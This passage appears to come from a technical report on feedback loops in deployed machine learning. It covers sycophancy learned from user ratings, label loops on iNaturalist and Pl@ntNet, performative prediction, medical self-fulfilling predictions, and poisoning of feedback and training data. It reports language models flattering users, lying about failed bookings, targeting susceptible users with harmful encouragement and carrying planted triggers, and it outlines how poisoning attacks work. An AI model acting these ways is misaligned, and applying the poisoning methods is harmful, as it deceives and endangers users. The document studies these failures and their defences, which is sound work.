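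The GPT-4o case shows why that condition matters. Users in the A/B test liked the faulty model and returned to it more often, so OpenAI's metrics favoured releasing it. Users exposed the fault within days of the full release, which partly supports Cursor's argument, but by then the model was already serving everyone. Opinion may have changed because flattery is pleasant in a single reply but becomes ridiculous once people see that everyone else is getting it too.

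Engineers found even Composer's second hack by tracking how often the model made edits, not through user complaints. Programmers do have an advantage over people seeking advice, because broken code eventually fails, while someone whose mistaken belief a chatbot has confirmed may never find out. Cursor's argument therefore applies best to faults that users can see and dislike, and hardly applies to faults they enjoy.

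### The 2024 experiments on susceptible users

Before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had tested how far training on approval could change a model's behavior. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model on those ratings with KTO and used the updated model in the next round.

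They built four settings with a total of 128,000 different opening situations:

| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful urge, such as using drugs | Encourage the urge |
| Travel booking | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim it had succeeded, or discourage the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful | Having tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the dangers |
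| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first, every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic for the therapy-style chat, so the researchers repeated that experiment with two kinds of users. Some had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they approved when it encouraged their harmful urges. The others were independent and preferred sound advice.

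Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while treating everyone else properly. In a simplified case, suppose susceptible users approve only of encouragement and all other users approve only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice then gets 98% approval, and encouraging everyone gets 2%. A model that can tell the two groups apart can get 100%, so training rewards it for doing so, even though the gain is only two percentage points.

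The obvious remedies helped only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, but the model in the therapy-style chat remained harmful. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

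Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users. The tests didn't contain the personal details that set off the harmful behaviour. Safety examples even improved the test scores of models that were still harmful.

The experiments show that this kind of targeting can happen, but not how common it is in real products. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and the simulated users were designed to reward particular faults. Larger models, with up to 27 billion weights, also became more harmful, so the result wasn't limited to one small model.

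### What later research adds

Research with real users supports one of the experiments' main assumptions. *Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a person's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over their personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the person's beliefs, most often because Claude validated what they already thought.

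Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Some people later regretted following Claude's advice. They sent messages Claude had drafted, then returned and wrote things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given before they sent the message could not have reflected that regret.

The study didn't train a model on those ratings, so it doesn't show that Claude learned to target anyone. People may also have good reasons to value advice that an automatic classifier flags as risky. But the study shows that approval from real users can be higher in the conversations where an operator should be most careful.

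Naveed and Fain found that stronger sycophancy earned no better ratings than the baseline, so training on ratings may not push a typical user's conversations towards ever more flattery. But they reported averages for people discussing ordinary policy questions, and an average could easily hide a susceptible 2% of users.

OpenAI's work on GPT-5 partly addresses the booking problem. During training, the company gave its reasoning model impossible tasks and broken tools, and rewarded it for reporting that it couldn't finish. In a test with broken browsing tools, the model gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for the earlier o3 model. This is encouraging for cases where the developer knows the tool has failed, but it doesn't help when nobody has a record of the right outcome.

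### Which remedies are worth using?

Delaying the rating gives people time to find out whether the advice worked. After the April 2025 failure, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. How OpenAI measures that satisfaction matters, because counting how often people return would have favoured the faulty update. A study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, but returning often does not prove that people benefit.

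Operators would do better to ask a sample of users, weeks later, what they did with the advice and whether they would follow it again. Such surveys are slow, and many people won't answer. Users who still believe a false claim will also rate it well, however long the operator waits.

Operators can avoid that problem by checking the outcome directly where a record exists. A booking system can show whether there is a ticket, and a test suite can show whether code runs. Operators should use such checks instead of a user's approval whenever they can, but some questions, such as whether someone should leave their partner, have no record to check. Operators shouldn't expect training on checkable answers to reduce the model's tendency to please users on other questions. In Yang and colleagues' tests, one model agreed with users' opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after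 a further stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

For questions like that, operators need separate tests for sycophancy, and a single score isn't enough. Naveed and Fain's two sycophantic versions both validated users in 94% of replies. But when the researchers described the same conflict from each person's side, the strongly sycophantic version told both people they were right 63% of the time, compared with 41% for the mild version. Agreement is sometimes appropriate, so the SycoDrift test in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) separates appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correcting.

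To catch the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, an operator should also test the same request with different personal details. If the model warns a confident user about drugs but encourages a dependent one, the comparison reveals a fault that an average score would hide. The tests should include conversations like those used in training, since a general test may not contain the details that trigger the behaviour.

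Limiting the weight of user ratings takes little effort and would help with broad flattery, as in the invented example of the two replies. It is less reliable when the model targets susceptible users. If the other reward signals don't detect harm to such a user, even a small reward for pleasing them can determine which reply the model learns to give. Developers therefore also need a signal that penalises the harm itself.

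Ratings are safer when used to choose which conversations people review. OpenAI found that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so those replies are worth reviewing. Reviewers should also check a sample of highly rated conversations about health, relationships and beliefs, because a harmful reply that pleased the user won't appear among the complaints.

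## When a model's own predictions return as training data

A retrained model can learn to repeat its predecessor's mistakes. For example, someone might photograph a beetle and accept the wrong name that iNaturalist's model suggests because they don't know the right one. If a second person agrees, the wrong name becomes the photograph's label. The next model trains on that label and becomes more likely to suggest the same wrong name for similar beetles. This self-reinforcing loop, in which a model's predictions shape future training data, can occur even when everyone involved is honest and well-meaning.

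### Accepted suggestions on iNaturalist

Members of iNaturalist's forum have described this loop in several threads. In *Don't use computer vision*, one member blames the loop for many of the problem groups on a cleanup list kept by volunteers. Another objects, in *Problems with Computer Vision and new/inexperienced users*, that the algorithm gets several votes when several people accept the same suggestion. If the two people whose votes settle a name both just click the top suggestion, the label is only the model's own prediction.

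Fungi are a particularly hard case because volunteers often can't find the right name by examining a photograph more closely. A mycologist explains in *Log computer vision taxon guesses* that photographs often don't show enough to identify a fungus to species, or even genus, but that many members confirm species names anyway. These observations become "research grade", iNaturalist's status for records with a confirmed name. The model then trains on them and helps produce more.

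Corrections also return as training data, and they can even remove a species from the model, as loarie notes. A commenter on iNaturalist's *A new computer vision model v2.3 including 1,624 new taxa* expected the model to lose one *Eucereon* moth after volunteers re-identified many photographs in that genus. But a commenter on iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.11) with 1,256 new taxa* had corrected thousands of wasp and bee identifications over several months and noticed no clear improvement.

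These anecdotes don't show how many errors begin with a suggestion. *Identification challenges of Castilleja (Orobanchaceae) on iNaturalist* (Bürger and Chory, 2024) comes closest to measuring this. It covers 105,218 observations of Indian paintbrushes, a genus of about 200 wildflowers that are hard to tell apart. First identifications that came from the model matched the eventual research-grade name 53.3% of the time, compared with 48.5% for other first identifications. Observations that began with a suggestion also reached research grade faster, in a median of 3.5 days instead of nearly eight.

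The model's suggestions may have been better than people's own first guesses. But if later identifiers tended to follow the suggestion, that would also raise the match rate and speed up agreement, even where the name was wrong. Bürger and Chory treated the research-grade name as correct and didn't recheck the plants, so their figures can't separate the two explanations. Nearly half of the model's first identifications differed from the final name, though, so members don't accept everything it proposes.

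Rare species are at greater risk. The model often misidentifies *Castilleja puberula*, a plant of conservation concern in Colorado, as a more common relative, and many observations of it never reach research grade. If these errors persist, a rare plant may never have the 100 photographs required for inclusion in the model.

Across iNaturalist as a whole, the labels look fairly good. In *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct*, iNaturalist describes a check of randomly chosen observations, for each of which it tried to find five people with a record of improving identifications in that group of organisms. White, Soltis and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying error in occurrence data*, compared iNaturalist's records of flowering plants in the southeastern United States with museum specimens and found no significant difference in accuracy. They also cite evidence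 that suggestions influence later identifiers less than critics had assumed. Neither result rules out serious feedback loops in small or difficult groups, which have little effect on an average.

iNaturalist's routine tests of its models are less informative about this problem. As iNaturalist explains, they count a prediction as correct when it agrees with the community's name. If the community got that name by accepting an earlier model's mistake, the new model scores a point for repeating it.

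### How errors build up

An invented example shows when such errors level off and when they take over. Suppose a share a of the labels in each round copies the model, and people produce the rest without its help. People working alone make errors at a rate h. The model makes c times as many errors as there were in the labels it trained on. If e is the current share of wrong labels, then:

next round's error = a × c × e + (1 − a) × h

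Let h be 5% and c be 1.3, so that a model trained on labels with 5% errors gets 6.5% of its own answers wrong. Starting from labels with 5% errors, the results are:

| Share of labels that copy the model (a) | Error after 1 round | Error after 10 rounds | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.5% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 60% | 5.9% | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| 75% | 6.1% | 15.1% | 50% |
| 80% | 6.2% | 19.4% | No stable level |

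The error settles when next round's error equals e, at (1 − a) × h / (1 − a × c). Once a × c reaches 1, it never settles. At 80%, the calculated error eventually exceeds 100%, which is impossible, so something would have to change before then.

Raising the copied share from 60% to 75% adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the error after one update, but makes the final error more than five times as high. An operator who compares each model only with the previous one could therefore miss the trend for a long time.

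Copying the model isn't always harmful, because c can be less than 1. If people mislabel a beetle in many different ways, the model may learn the most common answer and make fewer mistakes than they do. With c at 0.8 and 75% of labels copied, the error settles at 3.1%, below the rate for people alone. The loop is most dangerous where the model exaggerates a mistake that people already make, such as mixing up two similar species, and few people can correct it.

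The example assumes every round starts with entirely new labels. Errors would build up more slowly on a site that keeps its old labels and adds to them. Corrections also slow the buildup, because a copied label that someone later overturns no longer counts towards *a*.

A model's predictions can distort its training data even when each one is the best guess available. Suppose 60% of a set of blurry photographs show species A and 40% show species B, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always picks the likelier species labels them all A. If people accept those labels, species B disappears from that part of the training data. A model that randomly labeled 60% of them A and 40% B would preserve the proportions, but it would be right only 52% of the time instead of 60%.

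In experiments with image and language models, *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that the loop was usually more stable when the models answered more like the second model. It also shows that retraining can make a model more useful while amplifying its biases. The amplification has an upper limit if the model stays well calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things happen.

### Why a stable model need not be a good one

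*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. In its first example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely.

D(θ) is the data that results from deploying a model with weights θ. In repeated retraining, developers find the weights that best fit D(θ), deploy the model with those weights, collect the resulting data and start again. A model is at a stable point if retraining on the data its deployment produces gives back the same model.

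Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a single stable point, wherever it starts, if:

ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how much the data can change when the weights change, γ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around the best weights, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the example with copied labels, the corresponding factor is a × c. When it is below 1, each round multiplies the gap between the current error and the final error by a × c.

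When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts 0.5 or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Each retrained model fits the previous outcomes perfectly but causes the opposite outcomes next, so the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. A traffic app could have this problem if every driver avoided whichever road it predicted would be busy.

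A model's error rate can be stable and still be high. The 50% error rate in the table is stable because a model trained on labels that are half wrong produces new labels that are also half wrong.

Even a stable model with accurate probabilities may not have the lowest possible prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the chance of heads is 70% plus one-fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 70% raises the chance of heads to 74%, and a forecast of 74% raises it to 74.8%. Retraining moves the forecast towards the stable point, 75%.

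| Forecast of heads | Actual frequency of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 83.3% (lowest error) | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The higher forecast overstates the chance of heads, but it reduces the average error by making the coin more predictable. Retraining doesn't find the higher forecast because each round treats the current data as fixed, even though a new forecast would change them. The two forecasts are close together when predictions only weakly influence outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between the two models' weights is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how quickly the loss can change with the data.

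The model with the lowest error isn't necessarily best for people. For example, a bank could make its predictions more accurate by pushing risky customers into default.

The original proof assumes a loss with a single, well-defined minimum, which neural networks generally don't have. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by treating the data as dependent on the model's predictions instead of its weights. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, reports that repeated retraining can reach stable points for neural networks too, and that discouraging large changes between versions can help.

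Another way to steady the loop is to train on data collected under several earlier models as well as the latest one. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that this reaches a stable point in a wider range of problems than training on data from the latest model alone. It was also faster in their experiments. An archive of old examples can therefore help steady the loop as well as reduce forgetting, though the stable point may still be a poor one.

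### Pl@ntNet's model as a voter

Pl@ntNet's researchers considered letting the model vote on labels alongside people. When Lefort and colleagues treated the model as an ordinary user, its weight grew until its votes outweighed those of the human voters.

Pl@ntNet gives more weight to voters who have correctly identified more species, and a model that votes on every observation collects species much faster than any person. If it correctly named all 11,425 species in the study on other people's observations, its weight would be about 30, as much as 41 newcomers combined. As its weight grows, its vote decides more of the labels, and those votes are then counted as correct identifications. The next model would learn mostly from the previous one's predictions, much like Kongsilp's small models, which got worse after training on work they had approved themselves.

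Lefort and colleagues tried three alternatives:

- **Fixed weight:** the model always has a weight of 1.7.
- **Invalidate only:** the model has the same weight, but it can only remove a label from the training data, not help to validate one.
- **Confident votes only:** the model votes with a weight of 1.7 when the probability it gives its answer is above a set threshold.

The researchers gave the model's vote a weight of 1.7 because that is too low to validate a label alone but can still bring a label's share of the weight below the required 70%. For example, two users with weights of 1.95 each fall just short of validating a label alone and have a combined weight of 3.9. If the model disagrees with them, their share falls to 3.9 / 5.6, just under 70%, and the observation is excluded. A single user needs about 27 correctly identified species to keep a label valid when the model disagrees.

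A fixed weight doesn't break the suggestion loop, though. If one newcomer accepts the model's suggestion, their 0.74 and the model's 1.7 add up to 2.44, which is enough to validate the label even though neither vote is independent of the model. The invalidate-only option avoids this problem, but it can't replace a wrong label with the right one, and it could remove correct labels for rare plants that the model doesn't recognise.

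In the tests, letting the model vote only above a confidence threshold of 0.7 matched the experts' labels most closely and kept the most data. However, the model had trained on Pl@ntNet's own database, which probably included many of the test plants, so some of this agreement may have come from labels it had already learned. The model was also overconfident in its highest-scoring answers on observations where users disagreed. Lefort and colleagues therefore advise against using the method until the model is recalibrated.

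### When medical predictions change the outcome

A wrong suggestion on iNaturalist affects only the label given to a beetle, whereas a medical prediction can change what happens to the patient. The hospital's records may therefore be accurate, and the next model trained on them may still learn the wrong pattern.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, studied false alarms that cause the outcome they predict. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. The doctors trust it and give pain relief instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The record appears to confirm the prediction, and a model retrained on it becomes more likely to predict death for similar patients.

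The researchers simulated this using records of 31,269 intensive care stays. Without the loop, a model retrained each year did much better than one trained on the first two years and never updated, but when false alarms turned into recorded deaths, the model that was never updated did better. The damage was smaller when the simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement, and when retraining used all the old data instead of just the latest records.

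In one experiment, false alarms kept rising with retraining while AUC, a common measure of accuracy, stayed steady. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Retraining left that order almost unchanged but moved more healthy patients past the alarm threshold.

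Successful warnings cause the opposite problem. If a model flags a dangerous pattern and doctors save the patient, the record shows the pattern followed by survival. A model trained on such records may learn that the pattern is fairly safe. *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* examines what happens when a hospital replaces a risk score that already guides treatment. The old score's warnings helped patients survive, so a new model that learns to give lower risks could remove those warnings.

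In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this effect with data from 130,000 patients. They set the models to catch 90% of deaths. When 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one round of retraining lowered AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, which means the model would raise false alarms for 73 of every 100 survivors, up from 56.

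Prevented deaths may not explain the whole drop. The simulation also assumed that 1% of patients the model correctly rated as low-risk died because staff neglected them. Those deaths would also distort the data used for retraining.

One model can also spoil the training data for another, so a hospital could have this problem without ever retraining an existing model. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that predicted kidney injury, which can lead to death, and then trained a new model to predict deaths. Even when only 5% of the first model's correct warnings prevented an injury, the second model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58.

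Evidence from a live system suggests a smaller effect. CHARTwatch has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts through surveys and medical records. Clinicians had expected 36 of them, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. The researchers used these observations to simulate retraining and estimated that each round lowered AUC by less than 2%, although the losses added up over repeated rounds.

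These estimates are more realistic for CHARTwatch than the earlier simulations because they draw on how its users responded. They remain uncertain, since nobody can observe whether a patient who survived after an alert would have died without it.

All three groups tested leaving affected patients out of the training data. Adam and colleagues got the best results in their simulations by dropping every patient the model had flagged. Colacci and colleagues removed only flagged patients who didn't deteriorate, which also appeared to help. Vaid and colleagues found that neither removing patients whose predictions staff had acted on nor marking them in the data restored the lost specificity.

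Removing patients from the training data also discards useful evidence. A flagged patient who stays well may have been saved by the alert or may never have been in danger. If the hospital drops both kinds, the model loses the patients who were never in danger, whose records could teach it to raise fewer false alarms.

Never retraining isn't a lasting solution either, because it leaves the model exposed to data drift (Adam, Chang and colleagues, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, 2022).

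### Keeping some labels independent

The most direct remedy is to collect some labels from people who haven't seen the model's suggestion. Beginners often can't name a beetle without help, but the second person to identify it can work without seeing the suggestion or the first person's answer. If the two agree, at least one of them reached the label independently. Not every label needs to be checked this way. In the invented example, reducing the copied share from 75% to 60% lowered the final error from 50% to 9%.

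Operators should also handle a random share of cases without the model and have experts check the resulting labels. Random selection matters because people who ignore suggestions may know more than people who use them, or may photograph different things. Bürger and Chory's comparison has this weakness. If 5% of unassisted labels are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 would usually estimate that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Comparing this estimate with one from a similar sample of assisted labels would show whether the suggestions were adding or removing errors.

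Hospitals can't withhold warnings so freely, because a patient could die if an alert is missing. Adam and colleagues also reject randomised predictions, arguing that doctors would lose trust in a model that treated two similar patients differently. A hospital that introduces a system one ward at a time could instead use records from the wards that don't have it yet, as long as it accounts for differences between the wards' patients.

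Both remedies require the operator to record, for each label, the model version, the suggestions it displayed, whether the person saw them before answering, and what the person chose. The operator can then avoid counting two accepted suggestions as two independent opinions, and can estimate how much of the training data copies the model's suggestions. In medicine, the record should also include whether staff acted on the prediction. Vaid and colleagues warn that without this information, a hospital may be unable to measure a model's true effect on care.

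iNaturalist keeps part of such a record. It puts an icon on identifications that people pick from the model's suggestions, but as a member points out in *Problems with Computer Vision and new/inexperienced users*, the icon doesn't show whether the person already knew the species. Another member was fairly certain, in *Log computer vision taxon guesses*, that the site doesn't store the suggestions themselves. Running an old model again can show what it would probably have suggested, but not whether the person looked at the list before deciding.

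## Deliberate manipulation of feedback, and defences against it

Feedback poisoning is deliberately giving false feedback so that retraining changes the model for everyone. In the loops described so far, errors spread because people trusted a wrong suggestion or enjoyed a flattering reply. A poisoner chooses which error to spread and can change tactics when the operator reacts.

### Who might do it, and what they can reach

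Pranksters want attention and can gather many people at short notice. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings on the CNN app to try to lower its rankings. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes the incident, drawing on Bursztein's work on Google's defences against abuse.

Advertisers can pay others to manipulate feedback for them. Resnick and Sami report in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* that a side market emerged in which people bought votes for their articles on the news-sharing site Digg. Competitors may prefer to damage a rival, and Bursztein reproduces a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. Political groups may care more about a model's tone than about any single fact.

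What these people can do depends largely on the kind of feedback the operator collects:

| Feedback | What an outsider controls | What an outsider doesn't control |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs on a chatbot's replies | The request and the rating | The wording of the reply |
| Labels, corrections and translations | The proposed answer | Other people's votes |
| Edits kept in a code editor | Their own code, and which suggestions they keep | How the operator interprets their behaviour |
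| Public collections of preference pairs | The request, both replies and the choice between them | How developers use the collection |

The last kind of access is the most powerful. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added pairs that favoured or disparaged a target, such as Coca-Cola, Shell or refugees, to two public collections. The added pairs amounted to 1% to 5% of the originals. In 80% to 95% of comparisons, a reward model trained on the result scored the planted kind of reply above the one people had originally preferred. One round of training against that reward model was enough, in most of the experiments, to double how often the language model produced such replies. An ordinary chatbot user can't write the replies that go into training, so these figures don't apply directly to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

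### From spam filters to chatbots

Spam filter operators faced poisoning early, because the filters learn from users' mail and spammers profit when their messages get through. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. A more focused version stopped a victim from receiving particular emails. Bursztein reported that spammers made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to mislead Gmail's filter by marking masses of spam as "not spam".

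Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is a more famous but less certain case. It soon began posting offensive messages, and within 24 hours of its launch Microsoft was blaming a coordinated attack. PCWorld reported that the company didn't explain how the attack worked. Many people believe that users told Tay to repeat phrases and that it then added them to its vocabulary, but if it only repeated them, nobody poisoned its training.

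Translation services have let users suggest better translations, which gives outsiders direct control over the wording. A column in the NZ Herald argues that this is "very likely" how Google Translate came to render the Korean for "Supreme Leader", Kim Jong Un's title, as "Mr. Squidward", a cartoon character, though this is an inference from the result. In June 2019, Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that Google Translate was turning "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China" into a sentence containing "happy". The cause of that error is even less clear, since it could have been user suggestions or an ordinary software fault.

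Microsoft was more forthcoming when its Bing translator rendered "Daesh", an Arabic name for the Islamic State group, as "Saudi Arabia". A Microsoft vice president attributed the error to crowdsourced translations, which could appear first once more than 1,000 people had suggested them, according to The Independent's *Microsoft search engine Bing translates Isis acronym 'Daesh' to 'Saudi Arabia'*. An attacker who learns of a fixed threshold like this knows exactly how many accounts to obtain. Google turned off its own Contribute feature for Translate in March 2024, though Google (2024) said the reason was that its systems had improved, not abuse. Users can still send feedback about a translation.

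Meta expected trouble when it put its research chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website in 2022. The site asked users for a reason after each thumbs-down. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that they planned to retrain the chatbot in large batches instead of continuously, and to filter the data based on each user's overall behaviour. In a sample of users' messages, crowdworkers judged 31% to be of poor quality and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate, or about one message in eight overall.

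### What false ratings can teach a model

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 2025) is the clearest test of poisoning through ratings alone. The attacker could only type requests and rate the replies, as any chatbot user can. The researchers used KTO to train open models with 7 billion weights on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned and the rest from an ordinary public dataset.

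| What the false ratings promoted | Multiple-choice tests | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact about an invented animal | Rose from 5% to between 51% and 65% | Model kept its original answers |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 81% | Model kept its original answers |
| Code that skips a security check | Rose to 53% | 60% |

The models' scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an operator who looked only at such a test would have missed the attack.

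The difference between the two columns matters because a multiple-choice question shows the model the false answer, which it only has to prefer, whereas someone who asks an open question gets the false answer only if the model produces it unprompted. False facts did not appear in open answers even with 5,000 training examples, 40% of them poisoned. They appeared in 16% of open answers in a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, but few attackers could hope to poison half the examples.

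It was far easier to make the model write insecure code. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned the insecure pattern from its earlier training, so the ratings only had to make it more common. On this evidence, false ratings are a greater risk to coding assistants than to encyclopaedic answers.

The effect was also weaker under DPO, which trains on pairs of replies. The model chose the false fact in 11% of multiple-choice tests and produced it in 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those under KTO, but the 11% compares with 51% under KTO. The weaker effect does not make DPO a safeguard. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports high success rates against DPO in models that handle both images and text, with only 2% of the pairs poisoned. That attacker could craft the pairs, so DPO may have resisted the MIT attack mainly because ratings gave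 the attacker less control over them.

### Why the number matters more than the share

In the MIT experiments with financial news, honest feedback did little to dilute false feedback. One hundred poisoned examples were enough to have a clear effect, and the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time when they were mixed with 10,000 clean examples.

The likely reason is that training adds up many small changes to the weights, and every poisoned example pushes the model towards the same false answer. A clean example about cooking or grammar pushes it in some unrelated direction, so it doesn't cancel the push about share prices. Ten thousand such examples make the poisoned fraction of the data very small but don't counteract its effect. Only honestly rated examples on the same subject would do that.

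Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern in pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and planted documents meant to make a model write gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. One hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

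The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger phrase was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Neither study shows that an outsider can poison a commercial chatbot. Hillel and colleagues used small open models and acknowledge that companies may have safeguards they couldn't test. Their clean examples also came from a general collection, whereas a real product would have some honest users rating answers about the same subject as the attacker. Those users would probably outnumber an attacker on a popular subject, though not on an obscure one. Souly and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they used a service that lets customers supply the training data, which gives much more access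 than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They also didn't test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining survive later safety training, and further training on clean data gradually weakened one of their attacks.

Companies may also use ratings less directly than the MIT researchers did. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose developers found models of user reactions too easy to exploit as a target for reinforcement learning, so they used them only as additional scores when ranking candidate replies for training. Ranking reduces the influence of false ratings but doesn't eliminate it. Baumgärtner and colleagues also trained their language model on top-ranked replies, and the planted opinions grew more common from round to round, although in that experiment the poisoned reward model did all the ranking.

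### Checking accounts and capping contributions

If the outcome depends on the number of false examples, an operator should limit how many one person can supply. Suppose an attacker submits 100 false ratings from each of 20 accounts, 2,000 in all. If the operator uses at most five ratings from each account, only 100 enter training, a 95% reduction. But 100 is still the order of magnitude at which the MIT researchers saw an effect. A limit of one rating per account leaves 20, and the attacker can get back to 100 by adding 80 accounts.

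A cap therefore works only as well as the checks on new accounts. An operator can ask for a phone number or a payment, or ignore an account's ratings for its first few weeks. Bursztein warns that limits on each account also encourage attackers to buy accounts in bulk, which they can already do on a busy black market. Each check raises the price of an attack but also excludes some honest people, such as those who share a phone or won't attach their name to questions about their health. A waiting period also discards the feedback of everyone who tries the product only once.

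Caps discard the most work from the most diligent contributors. A cap of five would ignore 495 of a volunteer's 500 careful corrections. One alternative that Bursztein recommends is to give each further example from the same person less weight. For example, if the first rating counts fully, the second one-half, the third one-third and so on, 100 ratings have a combined weight of 5.2. The 20 accounts would have a combined weight of 104, almost the same as under a cap of five. Training would still use all 500 of the volunteer's corrections, although their combined weight would be only 6.8.

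A cap on each person's ratings per subject would restrict honest people less. If the limit were five ratings per species, a botanist could still correct 500 different plants, but 20 accounts pushing one false name could add only 100 labels. This is easy on a site with a list of species. A chatbot would first need software that recognises when differently worded questions are about the same subject, and an attacker would look for wordings it missed.

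### Learning whom to trust

An operator can also judge contributors by their record. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, developed filters for this purpose as part of Meta's BlenderBot research. They used labels from a mix of "helpers" and "trolls" to train a model to recognise unsafe messages.

The filters split the labelled messages into parts, train a model on all but one part and compare its predictions with the labels in the part left out. Disagreement makes a label suspicious. One label proves little, since people make mistakes and so do models, but trolls tend to be repeat offenders. One of the filters therefore combines the two kinds of evidence:

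score = α × trust in this label + (1 − α) × average trust in the same person's other labels

Trust in a label is the probability the model assigns to it, and α sets how much that trust counts relative to the average trust in the same person's other labels. With α at 0.5, a label with a trust of 0.6 scores 0.75 if the person's other labels average 0.9, but 0.40 if they average 0.2. A cut-off of 0.5 would keep the label in the first case and drop it in the second.

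Ju and colleagues made half the users trolls and measured how often the finished model misjudged new messages. In one setting, the trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. In another, they submitted only subtly offensive messages and marked them all as safe.

| Method | Error with no trolls | Error with trolls who mislabel | Error with trolls who pass off subtle abuse as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
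| Use every label | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious people | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove suspicious people, then suspicious labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove exactly the bad labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Considering both people and their labels gave the best protection against trolls who mislabelled ordinary messages. The last row shows what a perfect filter would achieve.

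In the column without trolls, the most effective filter seems to do little harm to honest users, raising the error from 4% to 5%. But when trolls were present, only 54% of the examples it removed came from them, so almost half were good. People who write in an unusual dialect, or who honestly disagree with the majority, would probably have more than their share of examples removed, because the filter counts disagreement as evidence of trolling. The experiments were also small, with about 200 training messages each, and had far more trolls than most products are likely to have.

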